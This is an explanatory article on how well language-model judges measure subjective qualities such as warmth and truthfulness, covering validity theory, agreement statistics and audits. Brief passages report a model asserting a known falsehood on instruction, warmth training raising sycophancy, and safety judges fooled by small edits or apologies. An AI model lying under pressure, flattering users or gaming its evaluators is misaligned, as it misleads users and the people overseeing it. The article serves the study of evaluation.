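# The limits of using language models to judge truthfulness, warmth and other subjective qualities

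## What an LLM judge is and what it is asked to measure

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to score, label or rank text, usually text from another language model. LLMs are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use judges to compare chatbots. Developers also use them to label data for later work and to train models to produce more of what the judge scores highly.

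Some of what an LLM judge grades can be checked against an answer key, such as whether a sum is correct. Other qualities have no answer key because they depend on how people understand and receive a text, such as whether a reply to a frightened patient comes across as warm, or whether a hedged medical answer leaves its reader believing something true. For these qualities, the judge's score replaces a human response that usually nobody collected, and its value depends on how closely it matches what people would have said. Researchers disagree about how close the match is, partly because "warm" and "truthful" can each mean several things.

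### What goes in and what comes out

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM judge as a function. Its inputs are the item to grade, a criterion such as fluency or safety, and sometimes a reference answer. The evaluator also decides whether the judge grades items one at a time, in pairs or as a whole list. The judge returns a number, a label or a ranking, and can add an explanation or suggestions for improving the text. In practice, the evaluator writes all the inputs and the scale into one prompt, and a short program extracts the score from the reply.

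The practice took its name and its usual form from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, who printed their prompts in full. To grade a single answer, they told the model to act as an impartial judge and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. The model had to write a short explanation first and then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format. A prompt for warmth in the same mould might run like this (both examples here are illustrations, not prompts from a published study):

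> Below are a user's message and an assistant's reply. Rate how warm the reply is, from 1 (cold) to 5 (very warm). A warm reply leads the user to believe that the assistant means well. Write one sentence of explanation, then the number.

And one for truthfulness:

> Below are a question, a reference answer and an assistant's reply. Label the reply TRUTHFUL if every factual claim in it is true, and UNTRUTHFUL if any claim is false. Check the reply against the reference answer. Write one sentence of explanation, then the label.

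The second prompt contains a reference answer, which can greatly reduce grading errors. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Failures fell to 6 when they told it to solve the problem itself before grading, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem in a separate session and pasted that solution into the prompt as the reference. GPT-4 could do much of the maths, but seeing the wrong answers led it to misjudge them. An evaluator can't write an equivalent reference for warmth, because there is no correct reply.

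Instead of scoring one text, a judge can be shown two and asked to pick the better one or declare a tie. A comparison can reveal small differences that two separate scores would miss, and Zheng and colleagues expected its results to change less when an evaluator switches judge models. But the number of comparisons grows quickly. Comparing every pair among 6 chatbots takes 15 comparisons per question, and among 20 chatbots it takes 190. The order of the two texts can also affect the verdict. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. A comparison also doesn't measure the level of a quality like warmth, so the warmer of two replies may still be cold.

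Social scientists call a quality such as warmth a *construct* because they cannot observe it directly and must infer it from indicators. An *operationalisation* is the procedure that turns the construct into a score, including the question, the scale and the rater. Each of the two prompts above supplies most of an operationalisation, and small changes to either can change what the score measures. If an evaluator replaces "leads the user to believe that the assistant means well" with "uses kind and friendly words", the judge will still return a warmth score from 1 to 5, but the score will measure vocabulary. A reply with nine true claims and one false one is UNTRUTHFUL under the second prompt, but would score 90% under a scheme that counted claims.

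### Why judges spread

Human rating is slow and expensive, and an early study suggested that an LLM judge could replace it with little loss. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including creative writing and mathematics. They collected answers from six chatbots, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 voted too. On the first turn, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Random voting would have produced agreement of 50% without ties and 33% with them.

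People widely quoted the first pair of numbers, usually as "GPT-4 agrees with people as often as people agree with each other". That was a fair summary of the experiment, but the experiment is now old, and it was narrower than the summary suggests. The figures leave out ties, about a third of the votes, in which a voter saw no clear winner or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. The six chatbots also differed widely in quality. They included GPT-4 itself and LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant. Agreement between GPT-4 and the voters rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so easy comparisons helped raise the overall figure to 85%.

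The voters had also judged only which reply was better overall. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict and had largely left out honesty. They expected that evaluators could assess honesty with similar methods by changing the prompt, which was reasonable, but their data did not test this. A judge can agree with people about which of two answers is better overall and still disagree with them about which is warmer or more truthful.

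Low cost also helped LLM judges spread. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 judge models, ranging from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. If each prompt, including the instructions and the text to grade, takes 1,000 tokens, a thousand judgements cost at most about five dollars, plus a little for the short replies. Norman and colleagues gathered some 541,000 judgements in five weeks. Chehbouni and colleagues identify four assumptions that brought judges into general use: that a language model can stand in for a human rater, that it is a capable evaluator, that it scales easily and that it costs little.

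### A laboratory's use of judges in 2026

AI companies now rely on LLM judges to measure some of the qualities that the 2023 experiment left out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with different safeguards), includes an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A language model acting as investigator sets up a scenario, plays the user and simulates any tools it needs, although some sessions use real tools on isolated computers. The model under test responds. A judge model, in this case the earlier Claude Mythos 5, then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, on a scale that goes up to 10. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations for each model, from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions.

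The dimensions include warmth and sycophancy. The card defines warmth as "defaulting to a positive attitude toward the user", including in disagreement where that is appropriate, and sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Mythos 5.1 scored lower on warmth than Mythos 5, and it was less sycophantic than earlier models.

The judge grades nearly every transcript on every dimension, even when a dimension has little to do with the conversation, so the average on a dimension depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. For that reason, Anthropic mainly uses the scores to compare models. It also reports 95% confidence intervals, which show how much an average might change with a different sample of investigations. The intervals can't show whether a person in the user's place would have found Mythos 5.1 less warm, because the user in most sessions was simulated.

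### What "truthfulness" can mean

People use "truthful" for at least four properties of an answer or of whoever gives it, and a judge needs different information for each.

The simplest sense of "truthfulness" is *accuracy*, meaning that what the text asserts is true. To grade accuracy, a judge needs the text and the facts, which come either from its training or from a reference answer. From here on, "truthfulness" means accuracy.

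A speaker is *honest* if it asserts what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. A judge that sees only a false reply therefore cannot tell whether it is a lie or a mistake. A test called MASK addresses this by asking the model separately what it believes, then checking whether it contradicts that belief under pressure from a user or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). When Anthropic ran MASK on Mythos 5.1, the model was less honest than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. For example, it followed instructions to assert that the moon landing was faked, while noting in its written reasoning that the claim was false and treating the request as low in harm.

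Yet in the automated audit, the same model scored as somewhat more honest than its predecessors. Both results may be correct, because the audit's measure of user deception covers unprompted deception, while MASK measures how well a model stays honest when someone pushes it to say false things. A reader who saw only one of the two scores, labeled "honesty", would not learn how the model did on the other behavior.

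A third property is *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. A judge needs many answers to grade this, because a single answer given with 80% confidence is either right or wrong. With only one reply, it can at most grade whether the tone of certainty suits the evidence, which is a different and more subjective question.

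A model that answered every question with "I have no comment" would never state a falsehood, so when the first trained truthfulness judge was introduced in 2021, truthfulness and *informativeness* were scored separately. How an evaluator scores abstentions can decide which model looks better. Anthropic tested its models on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that a model must answer from memory, and sorted each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The score Anthropic reports subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as zero. On that score, Mythos 5.1 came slightly below Mythos 5, by less than the margin of error.

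### What "warmth" can mean

Before measuring warmth, one has to decide whether it is a property of the wording, which anyone could find by counting endearments, exclamation marks and expressions of sympathy, or an impression that forms in a particular reader. The same sentence, "Oh love, come here, tell me everything", is warm from an old friend and unsettling from a bank.

Social psychology has a well-developed account of warmth. In the *stereotype content model*, associated with the psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick, people judge others mainly on warmth and competence. They judge warmth by whether the other party seems to intend help or harm, and competence by whether that party seems able to carry out the intention. Because warmth in this model means perceived intent, friendly wording is only one clue to it. People also tend to see those who cooperate with them as warm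 and those who compete with them as cold, whatever their manners.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, applied this idea to chatbots. They define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They needed a less expensive way than using readers to measure warmth across thousands of outputs, so they used a metric based on wording. GPT-2, a small older language model, computes how probable a text is after an opening such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said". A text gets a higher warmth score if it is more probable after the friendly opening. Other openings put a mentor or a lover on the warm side and an examiner or a dictator on the cold side. The calculation involves no readers, and a text gets the same score whoever it is for.

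Ibrahim and colleagues chose a metric that earlier researchers had checked against human ratings. They also collected their own ratings, which confirmed that people found the retrained models' outputs warmer than the originals'. This is a sensible way to connect warmth as an impression with warmth as a feature of wording: find wording that goes with the impression, then check with people that it still does. The check supports that link only for the kinds of text and reader it covered. Someone who wants a drug dose at two in the morning, for example, may take three sentences of sympathy as a sign that the chatbot is not listening.

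The study's main finding is a reason to measure warmth and truthfulness separately. Training five models to be warmer raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, across questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, graded those answers, and the researchers checked its scoring against human annotations. A judge that graded friendly answers more leniently on accuracy would have hidden part of the effect.

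Sycophancy lies between the two constructs, and its definitions also differ. Ibrahim and colleagues call a model sycophantic when it affirms a user's belief regardless of whether the belief is correct. They test for this by adding a wrong belief to a question ("I think the answer is London") and checking whether a previously correct answer changes. Anthropic's definition concerns excess and includes flattery and apology. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and suggests London. A chatbot that gushes over the question and then answers Paris is sycophantic by Anthropic's definition but passes Ibrahim and colleagues' test. A chatbot that replies "Yes, London" fails their test, though a judge looking for excess might find little in such a short reply.

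### Reliability, validity and the agreement statistics

Once an evaluator has settled on a meaning and a prompt, they can assess the scores for reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it, and *validity* is how well the score reflects the construct it is supposed to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error reduces reliability by making scores vary from one run to the next, while systematic error reduces validity by pushing them in the same direction every time. Measurement theorists further divide validity into several kinds.

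Reliability is the easier of the two to achieve. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their own verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. An evaluator can therefore make a judge much more consistent by lowering the temperature. But Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always chose whichever answer came first would be perfectly consistent, and its verdicts would provide no information about the answers. A warmth judge that counted exclamation marks would also be consistent without measuring warmth.

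To test validity, evaluators usually compare the judge's labels with human labels for the same items. The simplest statistic is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which the two give the same label. Its weakness is that two raters will agree on some items by luck, and on a great many if one label is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

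Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose human raters label half of a set of replies "warm" and half "cold", the judge also uses each label half the time, and the two agree on 80% of the replies. By chance, both would choose "warm" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the replies and "cold" for another 25%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the judge achieves 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

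Suppose 90 of 100 answers are truthful and a judge labels all of them "truthful". It agrees with the human labels on 90 answers, so pₒ is 0.9, which is higher than the warmth judge's. Chance agreement is also 0.9 (0.9 × 1 for "truthful" plus 0.1 × 0 for "untruthful"), so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. The judge missed all ten false answers, which it was run to find. A second judge that catches five of the false answers and wrongly flags five true ones also has 90% raw agreement, but its kappa is about 0.44.

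This basic form of kappa treats all disagreements alike, so on a five-point warmth scale, two raters who give a 4 and a 5 disagree as much as two who give a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha is a related coefficient that can handle more than two raters and ordered scales. The intraclass correlation, which suits numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or from noise.

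All of these coefficients measure whether raters agree, not whether they are right. Kappa, for example, stays the same if the judge and the human swap places. This may be acceptable for warmth in the sense of an impression, provided that the human raters resemble the text's intended readers. It is a problem for truthfulness, because when a fluent falsehood fools both the human raters and the judge, their agreement raises kappa.

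## The argument from measurement theory

Agreement between a judge and human labels doesn't show that either measures warmth or truthfulness. Psychologists and political scientists have long faced this problem with tests and surveys, and Chehbouni and colleagues applied methods from those fields to LLM judges. In a position paper with no new experiments, they collected from widely cited work the reasons researchers gave for using judges, and compared those reasons with what measurement theory requires. They concluded that the enthusiasm for judges may be premature, because adoption had outpaced serious study of what the scores mean.

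### From concept to score

The argument starts from a four-level scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The top level is the *background concept*, which covers everything people mean by a word such as "warmth". A researcher narrows this to a *systematised concept*, a single explicit definition. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, define warmth as the degree to which a text leads users to infer positive intent. The researcher then chooses an *indicator*, which for an LLM judge is the model together with its prompt and scale. Running the judge produces the *scores*. The measurement is valid if the scores reflect the systematised concept.

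Mistakes can enter at any step, and a more capable model corrects only some of them. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge meant to count the falsehoods that AI agents asserted while working in teams. The judge flagged any incompatible statement, so an agent that merely reported a teammate's error could be blamed for it. Three capable judge models made the same mistake when scored in the original way, because the fault was in the question.

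*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways an indicator can miss its construct. It can be too narrow, like a warmth prompt that covers only kind words and leaves out practical help. It can also be too broad and pick up something irrelevant, such as reply length. Messick thought every assessment has both faults to some degree.

### Seven kinds of validity

Chehbouni and colleagues take their list of tests from *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), in which Jacobs and Wallach compiled it from several social sciences to examine automated scoring of teachers, defendants and patients. The right-hand column applies each test to a language model that judges warmth.

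| Kind of validity | What it asks | What a valid warmth judge would show |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A letter of condolence scores above a parking fine |
| Content | Does the procedure cover the whole construct and only that construct? | The prompt asks about perceived good intent, including the brisk and practical kind |
| Convergent | Do the scores correlate with validated measures of the same construct? | Scores rise and fall with ratings from the intended readers |
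| Discriminant | Do the scores avoid tracking other constructs more than they should? | Scores do not simply follow length, fluency or agreement with the user |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related things that the procedure left out? | People who receive high-scoring replies more often say later that they felt supported |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what researchers already believe about the construct? | The same wording scores lower from a competitor than from a partner |
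| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Training a chatbot on the scores does not make it less accurate |

Research on LLM judges has concentrated on face and convergent validity. A measure that lacks face validity is probably bad, but having it proves little, and LLM judges have it easily because their written explanations read well. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at studies of these explanations and found that they had checked whether the explanations were coherent or stable, but none had checked whether an explanation described what actually produced the score.

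Discriminant validity is probably the hardest test for a warmth judge, because a warm reply is often also longer, more fluent and more agreeable than a cold one. Psychologists had a similar problem with social intelligence. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) reports that measures of it correlate highly with measures of mental alertness, which makes it hard to show that they capture anything separate. Some correlation between warmth and agreeableness is legitimate, since people do find agreement friendly, but the evaluator needs a theory of warmth to decide how much is too much.

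Theorists disagree about the table's last row. Messick objected to treating "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity, and held that the consequences of a score are part of what the score means. On either view, Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training for warmth raised error rates matters to anyone who plans to use a warmth score as a training target.

### Four assumptions about judges

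Chehbouni and colleagues organise their criticism around four assumptions behind the growing use of language models as judges, and link each one to the kinds of validity it puts at risk.

The assumption that a judge can act as a *proxy for people* rests on convergent validity, usually measured as a correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings from a public dataset. One such dataset, SummEval, contains machine-written summaries with human scores. Fabbri and colleagues, who built it, had annotators rate fluency from 1 to 5, defining fluency as whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical. They showed annotators five summaries together for comparison.

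Chehbouni and colleagues examined how three later studies asked LLM judges to assess fluency. One used its own definition, which added spelling, punctuation and word choice, and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which Chehbouni and colleagues point out is a term for a speech disorder. It tried scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100. The third gave no definition and asked the judge either to choose the more fluent of two summaries or to give a score from 1 to 10. None of the three presented five summaries at once.

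Changing a scale from 5 points to 100 may barely affect a correlation, but omitting the definition leaves "fluent" with whatever meaning the model learned in training. If the scores still correlate with the human ratings, the judge can predict those ratings, but it may be measuring something other than what Fabbri and colleagues defined. Three studies can't show how common this problem is. It may be worse for warmth, because fluency is a fairly simple quality and researchers define warmth in more varied ways.

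Evidence about how LLM judges apply criteria challenges the assumption that they are *capable evaluators*. Hu and colleagues found that these judges often use their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and that they confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Safety judges can also fail when outputs are manipulated. Eiras and colleagues made small changes to harmful outputs that led one judge to classify up to 100% of them as harmless, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that adding an apology could be enough to mislead a safety judge. These results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and some involve deliberate manipulation, which might not occur in an ordinary evaluation.

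*Scalability* matters most when developers use judges to train models as well as to test them. Judges tend to favour text from their own model family. If one model supplies the training data and a closely related model grades the result, the score can rise because the two share a style, which researchers call preference leakage. This lowers the score's predictive validity, because the increase is weak evidence of how the trained model will do with people.

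On *cost*, Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges are usually cheaper than people, but object that the price per judgement leaves out things such as energy use and the livelihoods of the crowdworkers whom judges replace. They compare judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers once praised it in nearly the same words, as cheap, diverse and scalable, and later found that the quality of its data had declined. This is an argument from analogy, and it is the paper's weakest criticism of the scores themselves, because a judge can be bad for crowdworkers and still measure warmth accurately.

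### Who validates the human labels?

Jacobs and Wallach argue that convergent validity requires comparison with measures whose validity is already established. Otherwise, agreement can give a false sense of security. They give the example of software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Two programs that both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes will tend to agree, and their agreement will hide the error they share.

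Researchers usually validate LLM judges by comparing their ratings with human labels, which is also the most common form of validation in the social-science work surveyed in *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026). This comparison is only as good as the labels, which need validation too. If the evidence for them is agreement with other labels, those other labels need validation in turn. Human labels are often poor. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text and found vague instructions and inconsistent or missing definitions. Elangovan and colleagues showed that a judge's correlation with human ratings can also look artificially high on items about which the humans were very uncertain.

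Comparing a judge with another machine measure is even riskier. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges' ratings of models' behaviour with the models' own answers to a questionnaire. The judges' ratings agreed with the questionnaire answers in a way that human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Without the human ratings, this agreement would have looked like evidence that both machine measures were valid. Adding more judges or swapping the order of the texts would not have exposed the problem, because neither removes a bias that all the judges share.

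The same work illustrates why it matters what the humans were rating. Judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, and human ratings at only 0.44. If "verbose" just means long, the judges did better. But if it means using more words than the subject needs, the human ratings may be closer to the construct, and the judges may have measured little more than length.

Researchers can often trace labels for truthfulness back to a document, a calculation or an experiment. Labels for warmth ultimately rest on readers' impressions, so their reliability depends heavily on whether those impressions are stable.

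### Non-attitudes

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers with little relation to each other. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can substantially change the distribution of answers.

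Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that non-attitudes also occur in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, and that the problem extends to LLM judges that replace human raters. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which an annotator rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. They had selected the cases for inconsistency, so this proportion does not show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

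They classified another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. An annotator twice rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, an annotator's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Inconsistent annotators rated requests as less harmful on average than consistent ones did, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this difference could come from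 the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better-trained models.

For warmth, an opinion formed on the spot is not necessarily a defect, because people form that impression as they read. But if an annotator answers the same question with 10 one day and 100 another, a model judge cannot match both answers, and if it matches their average, it reproduces a view the annotator may never have held. Repeating the question won't catch every problem, because one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both will look consistent. Several different ratings of a reply can also be reasonable, which is known as rating indeterminacy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people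 probably do have real preferences when one reply is clearly better than another.

### Two conditions for a valid judge

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns validity into a practical test. An evaluator edits a text and checks whether the judge's verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

For a fixed criterion, let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and y\*(x) the correct verdict. An edit T turns x into a new text, Tx. The edit is *construct-preserving* if y\*(Tx) = y\*(x), and *construct-changing* if y\*(Tx) ≠ y\*(x). Two probabilities then describe the judge:

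S = Pr[J(Tx) = J(x)] over construct-preserving edits (*invariance*)

R = Pr[J(Tx) ≠ J(x)] over construct-changing edits (*construct sensitivity*)

A good judge has both close to 1. The type of an edit depends on the criterion, not on the edit's size. Rewriting a formal reply in a casual style may change its warmth but not its accuracy, while adding the word "not" can make an accurate reply inaccurate. As defined, R counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction, so a judge that rated a reply warmer after someone deleted the sympathy would still get credit.

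Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's invariance, S, and its sensitivity, R, do not constrain each other. For any values s and r between 0 and 1, a judge could keep its verdict with probability s after an edit that preserves the construct and change it with probability r after an edit that changes the construct. These rules apply to separate sets of edits, so they cannot conflict, and the judge has S = s and R = r. Even extensive evidence that judges ignore length, order or formatting therefore would not guarantee that they notice a change in the construct. The proof only concerns what is logically possible, and measurement is needed to find out whether the two numbers are correlated in real judges. When Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, sensitivity was far below invariance.

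A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, and any score that treats S and R symmetrically must rate them equally. The arithmetic mean of S and R, for example, is 0.5 for both judges, so a pass mark below 0.5 would admit them. Chen and colleagues conclude that evaluators should always report both S and R.

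The conclusion is sound, but the proof is a weaker argument against single scores than it looks. A symmetric score must give the two useless judges the same value, but that value can be low enough to rule out both. The harmonic mean, 2SR / (S + R), gives each of them 0, and so does S + R − 1, which is how much more often the verdict changes when it should than when it shouldn't. However, a symmetric score doesn't show which kind of error a judge tends to make. A judge with S = 0.9 and R = 0.3 misses real changes and one with S = 0.3 and R = 0.9 reacts to irrelevant ones, yet both have a harmonic mean of 0.45.

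Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using Youden's index to choose a judge when the goal is to compare how often two models show some behavior. The index is the share of cases of the behavior that a judge catches minus the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose 10% of one chatbot's answers are untruthful and 20% of another's. A judge that catches 76% of the untruthful answers and wrongly flags 15% of the truthful ones will flag 21.1% of the first chatbot's answers and 27.2% of the second's. Both figures are too high, but the chatbots are in the right order, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6.1, which is the true gap multiplied by the judge's index of 0.61. A judge that ignores its input has an index of 0 and would show no gap. The calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both chatbots. If the rates differ,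 even a judge with a high index can get the comparison wrong.

Applying either method to warmth still requires people to decide which edits change how warm a reply is, or which replies in a test set are warm. Chen and colleagues gave that decision to three human annotators and set a minimum level of agreement in advance. Their test still relies on human raters, but the raters have the narrower task of judging whether an edit changed a reply's warmth instead of how warm the reply is.

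### What reliability statistics can miss

Some evaluators have borrowed statistics from classical test theory, the branch of psychology that separates a person's true score on a test from error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that these statistics can appear to describe a judge when they mostly describe the texts it graded.

One of them is KR-20, which gauges how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. For a judge that marks answers against a checklist, the answers take the place of the people:

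KR-20 = (K / (K − 1)) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of items on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of answers that the judge credits with item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the answers differ widely in quality, s² is large and so is KR-20. The formula has no separate term for the judge.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers, built so that the correct marks were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the reliability coefficient KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones, even though the judge had made errors on 4.72% of the items. The two values were this close partly by chance, because the judge's errors were clustered, and clustered errors can raise KR-20. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers varied in quality.

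Another statistic, the dependability index, is easy to mistake for the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. That probability is 1 for the error-free marks, but their index was between 0.54 and 0.68. The judge's error rates were much more informative. It accepted 10.4% of the points that answers had not made and rejected 0.1% of the points they had made. Zhu tested one judge on answers to only 13 questions, but the argument about KR-20 follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on which model does the marking.

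A warmth judge could be misread in the same way. If every reply in a test set is about equally warm, an intraclass correlation will be low even for an excellent judge, because the replies differ too little for anyone to rank them. Zhu proposes also computing each statistic on error-free labels, but no such labels exist for warmth. Teams can instead vary the wording of the judge's instructions and measure how much the scores change, which tests the judge's stability but not its accuracy.

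### Replies to the argument

A defender of LLM judges can accept most of this theory and still use them. Jacobs and Wallach call validity "always a matter of degree", and Messick held that no single form of evidence is indispensable if the other evidence is convincing. This partly weakens the regress argument. Human labels can be useful without being perfect, particularly when they agree with other evidence that has different weaknesses, such as what users do next.

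How good a judge has to be also depends on what it is used for. A follow-up paper, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), accepts that even moderate agreement with people can be enough if it suits the intended use. A rough warmth judge may be adequate for choosing which of two chatbot versions to test on real users, but inadequate for deciding whether a reply to a suicidal teenager is safe to send. Tying validity to purpose also makes more work for people who use judges. The paper notes that researchers often treat a judge as validated once and for all, even though evidence from one task may not carry over to another.

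Another reply is that human raters would fail many of the same tests. They are inconsistent, as the PRISM ratings show, and they share some of the judges' biases. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports an earlier comparison which found that people and LLM judges were both susceptible to authority bias but differed in their tendency to overlook misinformation. This reply is strong for accuracy, because people are only one way of finding out the facts and a good judge could well do better. It is weaker for warmth as an impression, because a judge's score matters only as a prediction of readers' reactions, however inconsistent those reactions are. Independent human errors also tend to cancel out across many raters, while running the same judge a thousand times repeats any bias it has.

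The argument's most serious limitation is that it identifies risks without showing how large they are. Chehbouni and colleagues say their review is not exhaustive, and Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can be steady but insensitive without showing how common such judges are. The theory would apply equally to a warmth judge whose ratings differ from its readers' on one reply in a thousand and to one whose ratings differ on one in three.

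## Large audits of LLM judges against human labels

Researchers estimate how often LLM judges disagree with people by running audits, in which many models grade the same human-labelled items. An audit can measure how consistent a judge's grades are when it repeats the task, and how often they match the labels on average. Most large label sets record a broader judgment than warmth or truthfulness, usually which of two replies a person preferred, so agreement with them is limited evidence that a judge can assess either quality.

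### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran one of the largest audits, testing 21 judge models from nine providers. They used 2,391 human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench, including ties; 350 items from JudgeBench, labelled for objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding; and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with one answer marked as better. They ran every judge at temperature 0 with the same prompt template and suppressed the reasoning that some models normally do before answering.

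Six of the 21 judges illustrate the range of results:

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Retest reliability | Position bias | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
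| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |

The last three columns come from MT-Bench. Retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Position bias is how far the first-placed answer's share of wins is from one half. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the two answers swap places.

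### Why raw agreement and kappa differ so much

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement greatly overstates how well LLM judges discriminate. On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51, and every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, and report that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

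The arithmetic doesn't support this. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5, so 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues assume three equally common labels, which lowers chance agreement to one third and gives a kappa of 0.775. Kappa would fall to 0.48 only if chance agreement were about 0.71. With two labels, that would happen if one label made up more than four-fifths of both the judge's answers and the people's.

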